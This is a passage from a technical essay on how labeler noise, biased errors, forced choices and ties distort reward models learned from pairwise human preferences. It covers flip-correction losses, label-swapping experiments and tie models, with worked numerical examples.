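where F is an increasing curve and s(A, B) is the amount of noise in that particular comparison. A small s for gambles that differ in only one respect would explain why people rarely choose the worse one. But if s can vary without restriction, the model implies only that people choose the option they prefer more than half the time.

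None of the three accounts is clearly best. *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice* (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 2002) tested combinations of all three. According to the 2010 paper, it found that slips are rare but worth including alongside either of the other two accounts. Such a mixture also seems to describe labelers best. One chatbot response is seldom better than another in every respect, so perception error and random preference will usually be hard to tell apart in labelers' answers.

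### How noise gives the reward gap its size

If a person always chose A over B, B over C and A over C, any rewards in that order would fit the choices equally well. The size of the gaps between rewards can be inferred only if the person sometimes chooses differently. Under perception error, people reverse their choices more often when two values are close, so the rate of reversals measures how far apart the values are. In the Bradley-Terry model, two answers to the same comparison differ 39% of the time when the reward gap is 1, 21% when it is 2, and 2% when it is 4.6.

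The sizes of the inferred reward gaps depend on the exact shape of the curve. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) assumes only that labelers are more often right when the true gap is larger, which is enough to recover the order of the rewards but not the distances between them. Even two very similar curves can give different estimates of large gaps. Suppose a labeler chooses A over B 73% of the time and C over D 99.9% of the time. The logistic curve makes the second gap about seven times the first, while Thurstone's normal curve makes it about five times.

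Large gaps are also hard to measure because they produce few reversals. With 100 answers to one comparison, the standard error is about 0.2 for a reward gap near 1 and about 1.0 for a gap near 4.6. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses with similar rewards.

Under random preference, the same reversals occur because the person's preference itself changes. Someone might slightly prefer the more accurate response in 73% of states of mind and strongly prefer the kinder one in the rest. The fitted reward gap would still be 1 in favour of accuracy, because choices reflect how often each preference occurs but not how strong it is. If reversals are instead slips made at a constant rate, they give no information about the size of the gap, because they are equally common for large and small gaps.

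### The missing unit

Even if perception error is the right account, comparisons cannot show how large the rewards are in absolute terms. Write the Bradley-Terry formula with an explicit amount of noise s:

P(A over B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / s).

Doubling every reward and the noise scale s leaves every choice probability unchanged. A labeler whose reward for A is 1 higher than for B chooses A 73% of the time when s is 1, and so does a labeler with a gap of 3 when s is 3. The usual formula sets s to 1, so its rewards are in units of s.

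This is harmless if the noise is the same in every comparison, because doubling both the rewards and the penalty β would leave the trained language model unchanged, and developers choose β anyway. It causes problems when the noise differs between comparisons. Suppose the true gap between two answers is 2 for both a mathematics question and an ethical question, but the noise is 1 for mathematics and 4 for ethics. The fitted gaps are then 2 and 0.5. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the better mathematics answer by about 55 and those of the better ethical answer by only 2.7.

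Differences in noise between people cause similar errors. In *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, Keffert and Schweizer (2024) used people's choices between gambles to estimate how cautious each person was. When they assumed that everyone had the same amount of noise, one standard model produced estimates in a narrow range. When they let the noise differ from person to person, its estimates mostly agreed with those of other models.

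The unit can also change with the stakes. Sung and Wincelberg give an example in which Anne is more cautious than Bob and has less noise. Offered a sure $10 or an even chance of $4 or $16, Anne takes the sure $10 65% of the time and Bob takes it 62% of the time. Under the usual formula for their utilities, tripling the payoffs multiplies the differences in utility by about 1.25 for Anne but 2.16 for Bob. If their noise stays the same, Bob's choices become much more consistent, and the model predicts that he now takes the sure amount 74% of the time, compared with 69% for Anne. Sung and Wincelberg prove that, for the two most common utility formulas, some reversals like this remain even if noise varies between people and, within mild limits, between pairs of gambles.

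### Separating wants from errors

All these models assume that people tend to choose what they prefer. A labeler who picks A 73% of the time might instead prefer B by the same margin and usually choose the response they like less. Reversing both the sign of every reward and the person's way of choosing would produce the same answers.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this result. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", a rule that turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. More data would not help, since the result holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

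Simplicity is a poor guide to which explanation of a person's choices is right. Reversing both the reward and the planner hardly lengthens a description, so a sensible account of what someone wants is about as simple as its exact opposite. An even simpler account is that the person wanted whatever they did and never made a mistake. A realistic account would have to list many biases and how strongly each affects different decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their argument for the complexity of a realistic account is mostly qualitative, and that any measure of simplicity depends on the language used for the description.

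They conclude that inference needs beliefs about what counts as a reasonable want or a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply these "normative assumptions". People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. Asking a person which of their choices were mistakes helps only partly, since in one cited study some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

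The Bradley-Terry model makes the normative assumption that people choose the better response more than half the time. This is reasonable for obvious differences in quality, but less so when a bias pushes most choices the same way. If labelers usually choose longer responses, they may value the extra detail or mistake length for quality, and their choices would look the same in either case.

Random errors can mislead as well, even if they average out to zero. Suppose that on 70% of occasions A seems better than B by 1, and on the other 30% B seems better by 4. The person usually chooses A, although B is better by 0.5 on average. Concluding from these choices that the person prefers A requires assuming something about the shape of the errors, such as that they are symmetric.

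### What response times add

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows how response times can replace that assumption. People usually decide faster when one option seems much better, so the choices of B in the example should be fast, and an observer can take that speed as a sign that the 70% majority for A may be misleading. If the choices of B are slow, the person probably does prefer A. The precise condition is the time-limit test used in the later study of cyclic choices. In the kidney study, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer on a controversial pair. This suggests that they preferred their usual answer, although the averages combine different people.

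Response times can also show the strength of a preference. In the drift-diffusion model, a running balance of evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward gap, with random fluctuations, and the person answers when the balance reaches one of two boundaries. With boundaries at ½ and −½, the choice probabilities match those of Bradley-Terry, and the average response time is tanh(gap/2) / (2 × gap), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1.

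| Reward gap | Better option chosen | Average time, in the model's units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

A gap of 5 and a gap of 10 would produce nearly the same results over one hundred choices, but the larger gap halves the average response time. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) accordingly finds that response times help most when preferences are strong. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that for a simple class of rewards, the error in estimates from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially when response times are added. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model cannot learn to adapt to every new person's rewards from choices alone, but can if it also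 has response times.

These results assume the drift-diffusion model or something close to it. Even under that assumption, the missing unit cannot be recovered, because doubling the rewards, the jolts and the distance to the boundaries leaves both choices and times unchanged. Response times can still separate haste from a close decision. If a labeler answers inconsistently, fast answers may mean that the boundaries are close together, while slow answers probably mean that the labeler sees little difference between the responses.

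Real response times also depend on reading speed, the length of the responses and interruptions. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by comparing times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one labeler, and using only the order of the times. With simulated response times, the method needed 61% to 83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The test on language models used agreement between labelers as the sign of strength instead, so it does not show how well labelers' response times would work. A labeler who clicks without reading would be a particular problem, because a method that treats speed as a sign of strength would count the careless answer as a strong preference.

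## How wrong answers change the inferred reward

A labeler who means to pick A but clicks B, or who mistakes the longer response for the more accurate one, leaves a wrong answer in the data. Training fits the reward model to these answers as if they were true preferences. Their effect on the inferred reward depends on how many there are and whether they tend to favour the same kind of response.

The Bradley-Terry model allows for people sometimes answering against their usual preference, so such answers aren't necessarily wrong. If someone would choose A 60% of the time, the other 40% of their answers help the model estimate the reward gap. In a simulation, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 answers from a Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from what a perfectly consistent person would have said. Training still followed the same trend as with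 consistent answers, although the paper's theory predicts that it needs more comparisons to do so. The errors in this section are in addition to this ordinary variation.

### Random flips

Suppose a person would choose A over B with probability p, and an accident then reverses each answer with probability e. The record shows A if the person chose A and nothing went wrong, or chose B and the answer flipped:

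recorded rate of A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e.

If e is below one half, the recorded rate is above one half exactly when p is, so the order of the two options survives. But every rate moves towards one half. With 10% flips:

| True rate | Recorded rate | True reward gap | Fitted reward gap | Share of the gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 80% |
| 73% | 68% | 0.99 | 0.77 | 78% |
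| 95% | 86% | 2.94 | 1.82 | 62% |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 46% |

Large reward gaps shrink most because they are inferred from how rarely people choose the worse option, and even a few accidental choices make that look much more common. If 10% of answers are flipped, the recorded rate of choosing the better option can't exceed 90%, so the fitted gap for a single pair can't exceed 2.2, however strong the real preference.

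Wrong answers change the trade-offs in the reward. Suppose fixing a factual error is worth 2.94 and a slightly kinder tone is worth 0.41, so the correction is worth about seven times as much. If people give the wrong answer 10% of the time, it appears to be worth less than six times as much. With the penalty β at 0.5, training should multiply the odds of the accurate response by 361, but instead multiplies them by 38. For the kinder response, the multiplier only falls from 2.25 to 1.9. A developer can't fix this by lowering β, because that scales up every difference in reward by the same factor.

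Flipped answers also make the data stop fitting the Bradley-Terry model. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, A should lead C by 4. When 10% of answers are flipped, the recorded rates imply a gap of 1.41 for each of the first two pairs, which add up to 2.83, but a gap of only 2.05 between A and C. The fitted gap between A and C therefore depends on how often labelers compare that pair directly.

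Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a reward that is a weighted sum of features, such as accuracy and kindness, and comparisons spread evenly in every direction across those features. In this special case, randomly flipped answers shrink all the weights by the same factor, so the trade-offs between features don't change. Real comparisons may be less evenly spread. If one option is much better in most comparisons that differ in accuracy, but most that differ in kindness are close, accuracy will lose a larger share of its weight than kindness.

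Collecting more answers doesn't undo the shrinkage. The standard error of a recorded rate of 86% falls from about 3.5 points with 100 answers to about 0.35 points with 10,000, but the estimate still converges to 86% rather than 95%.

### Errors that favour one side

Errors need not be equally common in both directions. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a more general formula with two error rates:

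recorded rate of A = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p),

where a is the chance that a choice of A becomes B, and b is the chance that a choice of B becomes A. Setting both to e gives the earlier formula.

Suppose labelers would choose a long response over a short one 40% of the time if they all read carefully. Some of them skim and mistake length for quality, so 30% of the choices that should go to the short response go to the long one, and there are no errors in the other direction. The recorded rate for the long response is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 58%. The fitted reward gap changes from 0.41 in favour of the short response to 0.32 in favour of the long one.

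Only 18% of the answers are wrong here, and 10% would have been enough to produce a tie. If 18% of the answers were wrong at random, the short response would still lead by 0.26. Collecting more answers makes the developer more certain of the wrong order.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest one way many labelers could err in the same direction. A labeler who has spent weeks in stressful working conditions might start to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional reassurance. If such effects vary between labelers and average out to zero, they act like extra random noise. But if the conditions shift everyone's preferences the same way, averaging doesn't remove the shift, and it changes the inferred reward gap. Checking whether labelers agree wouldn't reveal the shift, because they would all share it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present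 this as a hypothesis and propose a way to test it, but have not measured the effect.

In the extreme case, the answers contain no sign of error. Luo and colleagues describe errors that occur exactly where two rankings disagree, so people who hold one ranking give the answers of people who hold the other. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that telling the two groups apart would require outside knowledge about how people make mistakes.

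### Correcting for a known error rate

If flips are random and the developer knows e, the formula can be turned around:

p = (recorded rate − e) / (1 − 2e).

A recorded 86% with e at 10% gives back 95%. Reward models rarely have a recorded rate for each pair, because most pairs have only one answer, so the correction has to go into the loss. Write L(d) for the usual loss, −log σ(d), where d is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. L(−d) is then the loss for the opposite answer. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose

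corrected loss = [(1 − e) × L(d) − e × L(−d)] / (1 − 2e).

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, provably equals the ordinary loss on the correct answers. It was developed for DPO but applies equally to reward models.

The conservative loss, an older remedy, has a plus sign where this one has a minus sign, and it has no division. Given a recorded rate of 86%, it trains the model toward (1 − 2e) × 86% + e, which applies the flips a second time instead of undoing them.

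| Loss, with e set to 10% | Rate it aims for | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86% | 1.82 |
| Conservative | 79% | 1.31 |
| Corrected | 95% | 2.94 |

The conservative loss can still be useful because it stops a single answer from driving a reward gap to infinity. The corrected loss makes that problem worse. Under the ordinary loss, the push to widen a gap fades as the gap grows. The corrected loss adds a constant e/(1 − 2e) to that push, which is 0.125 when e is 10%, so training keeps widening the gap even when it is already very large. With one answer per pair, only the limits of the network and stopping training early restrain the gap's growth.

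Another option is to put the flips into the prediction and minimise

−log[(1 − 2e)σ(d) + e].

Chowdhury and colleagues call this loss biased because its average differs from the ordinary loss on correct answers. But with enough answers, it leads to the same rewards as their loss. It also gives less weight to surprising answers, as Cao and colleagues' reliability weighting does, because both use the same formula.

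Correcting for flipped answers requires more data even when e is exactly right. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper limit on their method's error that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e), so the data needed for a given accuracy grow with the square of that factor. Compared with having no flips, this requires about 1.6 times as many comparisons at 10% flips, 6 times at 30%, and 25 times at 40%.

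They tested the loss by training the small language model GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and they flipped 40% of the answers. Ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, the conservative loss 0.83, and the corrected loss 0.99, as high as training on clean answers. With a separate reward model, the figures were 0.78, 0.87 and 0.94, so the conservative loss helped there.

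Luo and colleagues' simulations show how far a single error rate can correct the inferred reward. They estimated reward weights whose true values were known, and averaged the results over flip rates from 10% to 40%. In one set of simulations the flips were random, and in the other they depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The table gives the overall error, relative to the size of the true weights, and the angle between the estimated and true weights, which measures how wrong the trade-offs are.

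| Method | Random flips: error | Random flips: angle | Feature-dependent flips: error | Feature-dependent flips: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers | 0.16 | 9° | 0.17 | 9° |
| No correction | 0.63 | 22° | 0.67 | 34° |
| Chowdhury and colleagues' loss | 0.41 | 22° | 0.56 | 34° |

The correction brought the weights closer to their true size but left the trade-offs as wrong as before. The angle was much larger when the flips depended on a feature.

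### When the error rate is a guess

Developers don't know e. Suppose the true value is 10% and the recorded rates are 86% and 58%, as before.

| Assumed e | Large gap (true value 2.94) | Small gap (true value 0.41) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.82 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 2.20 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 2.94 | 0.41 |
| 13% | 4.29 | 0.44 |
| 14% | Infinite | 0.45 |

Guessing the flip rate too low leaves part of the shrinkage in place. A guess that is too high is more dangerous for large gaps, and overestimating by 4 percentage points makes the large gap here infinite. The small gap hardly changes, so a wrong guess also alters the trade-offs. In Luo and colleagues' simulations without any flips, using Chowdhury and colleagues' loss instead of the ordinary method nearly tripled the error, from 0.16 to 0.45.

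Estimating e from the answers is difficult because a recorded rate of 86% could mean a reward gap of 2.94 with 10% of answers flipped or a gap of 1.82 with none flipped. The best evidence comes from comparisons where one option is much better, because the rate at which people choose it levels off at 90% if e is 10% but should approach 100% without flips. This works only if the data contain such comparisons and people make mistakes as often on them as on hard ones. The experiments with kidneys and gambles contradict the second assumption.

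*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) assumes that the error rate e is below one half, since otherwise reversing every preference would explain the answers equally well. It estimates e from comparisons held out of the reward model's training, because a model can partly memorise the wrong answers it was trained on, which makes them look correct. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing e by cross-validation, which also tests each candidate value on unseen comparisons. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) nevertheless calls corrections that depend on estimated error rates brittle, because the rates are hard to estimate for reward models.

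### A separate error rate for every comparison

People probably make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore estimate an error rate for each pair of responses. Their method trains two models in turn:

1. A logistic regression predicts the error rate e for each pair. Its inputs are the responses' average length and the difference in length, similar measures of how improbable the text is, and the current rewards.
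2. The language model trains on the loss −log[(1 − 2e)σ(d) + e], using that pair's own e.

If the predicted rate is one half, the answer has no influence. If the rate is above one half, training moves towards the response that the labeler rejected.

Xu and colleagues prove that the method recovers the same rewards as training on clean data would, provided the error rates are right, and that it quickly finds the right error rates, provided the rewards are right. Neither proof shows that training both together leads to the correct answer when both start out wrong.

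In their tests, the new method was far more accurate than its rivals when answers were flipped. With 40% of the answers flipped in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of comparisons, a one-billion-parameter language model picked the better response in 52% of test pairs with ordinary DPO, 48% with Chowdhury and colleagues' loss, and 71% with the new method. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the figures were 65% with DPO and 79% with the new method.

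However, the flips suited the method, because Xu and colleagues generated them with the same kind of logistic model that the method uses, flipping every pair whose predicted error rate exceeded 80%. Human mistakes are unlikely to follow such a simple rule. When the researchers added no flips, accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but an AI judge preferred the new model's responses no more often than those of ordinary DPO.

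The method also cannot represent the length bias described earlier. Its inputs do not depend on which response the labeler chose, so it can learn that people err more when lengths differ greatly, but not that their errors favor the longer response. Representing that bias would require the formula with two error rates.

Luo and colleagues' method looks for individual wrong answers without using such features. It gives an answer full weight unless the answer strongly contradicts the model's prediction, in which case it reduces the weight or sometimes reverses the answer. Any such method has limited accuracy. Even a developer who knows the true rewards, and considers a flip as likely as not, would misjudge whether a single answer was flipped with probability 1/(1 + exp(gap)), where the gap is the difference in true reward between the two options. That probability is 5% when the gap is 2.94 but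 40% when it is 0.41, because a mistake is harder to distinguish from an ordinary choice when the rewards are close.

They also fine-tuned a language model after flipping 30% of its comparisons at random. A reward model then judged its responses against those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original answers, so a 50% win rate would mean that the flips did no net harm. When trained on the flipped data, ordinary DPO won 34.5% of the time, the conservative loss 29.9%, and Chowdhury and colleagues' loss, given the true flip rate, 40.0%. Luo and colleagues' method won 55.1%, and PLC-DPO, an earlier method that also adjusts each comparison, won 54.0%.

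It isn't clear that finding the wrong answers produced this gain. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO on data with no flipped pairs, scoring 52.8% and 53.8%. PLC-DPO corrected flipped and unflipped pairs at the same rate, yet did about as well as Luo and colleagues' method, which made half of its corrections on flipped pairs. Part of the gain may come from making training less sensitive to any surprising answer.

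### How accurate must the model of the person be?

All these corrections depend on a model of how people make mistakes, and that model will never be perfect. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers studied how errors in the model affect the inferred reward. They mainly used demonstrations, in which a person performs a task and a program infers the reward from the person's actions.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that for any model of a person and any set of observed actions from a continuous range, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but for whom the model infers a badly wrong reward. The observed actions are also the most likely ones for that person.

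The construction puts the model's error exactly where the data are. Suppose an observer sees someone pick 0.7312 from the numbers between 0 and 1. The observer doesn't know that people with one unusual reward are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number within a tiny distance of 0.7312. If that distance is small enough, this hardly affects their overall behaviour, so the model looks almost perfect. But the observed choice is overwhelming evidence for the unusual reward, and an observer who relies on the model will miss it.

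Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, and prove a more hopeful result under a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Then

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average model error.

The model error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's actual behavior and the behavior the model predicts. The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the reward moves away from its best value. A more accurate model of the person therefore lowers the limit on the reward error.

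They also recorded ten people trying to land a simulated spacecraft and trained a program to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The more closely the assumed model of the pilots matched this program, the more accurate the inferred landing target was.

This problem mostly does not carry over to pairwise comparisons. There are only two possible answers, so a model of how people answer that is close to the truth must get both rates nearly right. The exception is very lopsided pairs, where a small difference in rates can imply a large difference in reward. For example, rates of 99% and 99.9% imply reward gaps of 4.6 and 6.9.

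The positive result applies only partly here. Log-concavity has to hold for the person as well as for the model, and randomly flipping 10% of answers violates it whenever the true choice rate is below 25% or above 75%. A small model error can also reverse a close preference. In the example with the long and short responses, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is only 0.066. With c at 0.24, its lowest value between the true and fitted rewards, the formula allows an error of up to 0.74 in the reward gap. The actual error is 0.73, which is enough to rank the wrong response first.

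Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that mistakes can even help an observer infer the reward, if the observer understands them. They simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, and measured how well a program could infer each person's reward. Treating a biased person's mistakes as random was sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour. But when the program modelled the bias correctly, several biases revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. In one example, a short-sighted driver pulls out to overtake only if he cares about speed, while a far-sighted driver stays in lane either way.

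Similarly, in comparisons, a developer can infer the size of the reward gaps from how often people waver, but can infer nothing from random flips. A developer can at least correct for a known bias. If 58% of the recorded choices are for the long response, and the developer knows that 30% of the choices meant for the short response went to the long one, then the true rate for the long response is (58% − 30%) / 70% = 40%. Chan and colleagues also found that knowing the type of bias helped even when the estimate of its strength was slightly wrong.

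An observer can also be wrong about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because he never noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes he saw both infers that he likes paying more. In the worst cases, this kind of mistake leads the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants. Pairwise comparisons largely avoid the mistake because the options are the two responses on the screen, but it can still happen if a labeler reads only one of them.

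### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu measured how much flipped labels degrade real reward models. Wu took 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic had collected from people and randomly swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on up to half of them. Wu then trained two models on this data, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), and tested both on 8,552 other comparisons with their original labels.

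The average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses fell to half its original size at about 16% swaps for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of pairs that a model orders as the labeler did, fell much more slowly. These are the results for DeBERTa:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs whose order changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
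| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The flip formula explains most of this, since random flips shrink the gaps but preserve their order, and accuracy depends only on order. A developer who checks only accuracy would therefore probably not notice that 10% of the labels are wrong. More pairs changed order than the fall in accuracy suggests, because some changed from wrong to right.

Gemma's figure of 33% is harder to explain. According to the formula, a small gap halves at 25% flips and a large one halves sooner, so if the model had fully fitted its data, its gaps would have halved by 25%. Gemma went through the data only once, so its gaps may not have reached their full size even with the original labels. Wu also didn't test any rates between 30% and 50%, so the 33% depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

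Errors with a pattern seem to do more harm. When Xu and colleagues flipped 30% of UltraFeedback's labels using a rule based on features of the responses, DPO's accuracy fell by 13 points, compared with 4.5 points for DeBERTa in Wu's experiment. The models and data differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Wu also swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps and, separately, the 30% with the largest. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while swapping the clear ones left it largely intact. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most to what a reward model learns. If so, this matters a lot, because people waver most on close pairs.

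The result is surprising, though, and needs to be replicated. The usual loss most heavily penalises answers that contradict a large gap, so one would expect reversed labels on clear pairs to do more damage. The test was also harsher than real labelling because it reversed every close pair, whereas a person who can hardly tell two responses apart will still pick the better one about half the time.

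To see whether worse rewards lead to worse responses, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest for each prompt, and a reward model trained on the original labels then scored that response. The model trained with half the labels swapped selected responses that were no better than random ones, inevitably, because such labels contain no information about what people prefer. But its own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the responses were steadily improving.

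A model trained on these useless labels still tended to give longer responses higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.39. The model trained on the original labels also gave slightly higher scores to longer responses, with an ordinary correlation of 0.16, which rose to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were swapped. Random errors can therefore cause a systematic bias, because the network comes to rely on simple features of the text.

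The reference model learned from noisy labels too. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the labelers on about 63% of comparisons, which Wu takes to imply that 10% to 15% of the original labels were already wrong. If the researchers and labelers made independent random errors at the same rate, that rate would be about 24%. If they had different tastes instead, it could be much lower. If 12.5% of the original labels were wrong, swapping a random 16% of all labels would bring the total to about 25%. Wu's percentages therefore show how much added error halves the remaining signal, not how much total error a reward model can tolerate. Wu also judged the other models against the reference model, so the standard includes any mistakes the original labelers tended to share, such as favouring longer responses.

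## Forced answers, ties and abstentions

Some answers are wrong only because labelers have to choose. A labeler who finds two responses equally good and clicks one at random records a preference they don't have. A button marked "equal" would prevent this, but the Bradley-Terry model has only two outcomes, so a developer who offers the button must decide how to handle the "equal" answers.

Suppose 100 people compare two responses: 50 choose A, 20 choose B and 30 call it a tie. Dropping the ties leaves 50 answers for A and 20 for B, which implies a reward gap of 0.92. Tossing a coin for each tie gives about 65 for A and 35 for B, which implies a gap of 0.62. With the penalty β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by about 6 in the first case and 3.4 in the second. A forced choice has the same effect as the coin tosses if undecided people pick at random.

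A developer can also count each tie as half a win for each response. This gives the same gap as the coin tosses without their randomness. The loss for a tied pair is then

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d),

where d is the reward gap. It is smallest when d is zero, so each tie pulls the two rewards together, whereas a dropped tie has no effect on them.

### "Equal" and "cannot compare"

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips from Atari games and simulated robots, each one to two seconds long. People could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say they were unable to compare them. The researchers recorded "equally good" as half a win for each clip and left out pairs that people could not compare. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to flipping 5% of answers.

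This method treats indifference as evidence that two clips have equal reward. It treats incomparability as no evidence about their rewards, and leaves the comparison out. The distinction is sensible, but the reward model still gives both clips a number, and answers about other clips determine which clip scores higher. Training then favours that clip, even though the person couldn't compare the two.

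In some of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a program that had access to the true score. Two short Atari clips often both had a score of zero, so the program often reported a tie. The researchers note that ties still gave the reward model significant information, as long as they were not too common.

Practice has varied since then. Anthropic's early scale had no midpoint, and neither does the scale in HelpSteer3-Preference. Arena lets its users declare a tie. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports that ties there are most common between closely matched models. Meta discarded pairs of similar responses when training Llama 3 with DPO.

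Dropping ties makes sense for someone who only wants to know which of two chatbots people prefer, because a tie favours neither. Lee gives a rule for how many judgements it takes to detect a real difference nine times in ten:

number of judgements ≈ 2.63 / (winner's share − ½)².

In the example, A wins 71% of the decisive answers, so about 57 decisive answers are enough. Getting that many means asking about 82 people, since 30% call a tie. If a coin toss settles each tie, A's share falls to 65% and the rule requires 117 people. Counting each tie as half a win for each option avoids this increase, because a test that allows for the smaller spread of these scores also needs only about 82 people. When learning a reward, though, the size of the gap between the options also matters, and a tie is evidence that the gap is small.

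### Two models of a tie

Statisticians have extended the Bradley-Terry model to predict ties as a third outcome. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper reasoned in 1967 that people cannot perceive very small differences. In their model, a person perceives the reward gap with some error and declares a tie if the perceived gap is below a threshold. This is a noisy version of Luce's semiorder. Write each response's strength as p = exp(r), as before, and let ν be the exponential of the threshold. Then

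P(A chosen) = p(A) / (p(A) + ν p(B)) = σ(d − log ν),

P(B chosen) = p(B) / (p(B) + ν p(A)) = σ(−d − log ν),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Setting ν to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model. If two responses have equal rewards and ν is 1.5, people choose A 40% of the time, call a tie 20% of the time, and choose B 40% of the time.

Roger Davidson started from a different requirement in 1970. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain, he wanted the odds of choosing A rather than B to remain p(A)/p(B), as in Luce's choice rule. He also made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

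P(A chosen) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B) + 2ν√(p(A)p(B))),

P(tie) = 2ν√(p(A)p(B)) / (p(A) + p(B) + 2ν√(p(A)p(B))).

With ν at 0.25, equal rewards again give 40%, 20% and 40%. In both models, ties become rarer as the reward gap grows.

Here is what each treatment infers from the 50 choices of A, 20 of B and 30 ties.

| Treatment of ties | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.92 |
| Toss a coin or count half-wins | 0.62 |
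| Rao-Kupper, with ν = 2 | 0.69 |
| Davidson, with ν = 0.47 | 0.92 |

Both tie models reproduce the three percentages exactly, so this comparison alone cannot show which is right. A further comparison would hardly help. If B also leads a third response, C, by the same percentages, the Rao-Kupper model predicts that A beats C 67% of the time, ties 22% and loses 11%, while Davidson's model predicts 65%, 25% and 10%. Yet the gap between A and C is 1.39 under the Rao-Kupper model and 1.83 under Davidson's. Much of that difference comes from the units, and a developer could offset that part by changing β.

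*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) shows that Davidson's model is equivalent to two steps, in which a person first either declares a tie or decides to choose, and then chooses by the ordinary Bradley-Terry rule. Dropping ties therefore does no harm under Davidson's model. In the Rao-Kupper model, decisive answers don't follow the Bradley-Terry rule. With ν at 2, dropping ties enlarges very small reward gaps by a third but adds at most 0.69 to large ones, so small differences between responses gain importance relative to large ones.

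Neither model represents incomparability. In both, the chance of a tie depends only on the reward gap, so a tie is as likely between two almost identical responses as between two that differ greatly but have equal overall reward.

### What happens to the gaps when people must choose

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what a forced choice does if people's judgements follow the Rao-Kupper model and they pick at random whenever they would have called a tie. The fitted gap is

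d + log[(2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−d))].

The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so it shrinks the gap, but never by more than log((1 + ν²)/(2ν)). This limit is 0.22 when ν is 2 and people call equally good responses a tie a third of the time. It is 0.96 when ν is 5 and they do so two-thirds of the time.

| True gap | Forced ties, ν = 2 | Forced ties, ν = 5 | 10% random flips |
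|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 2.94 | 2.74 | 2.10 | 1.82 |

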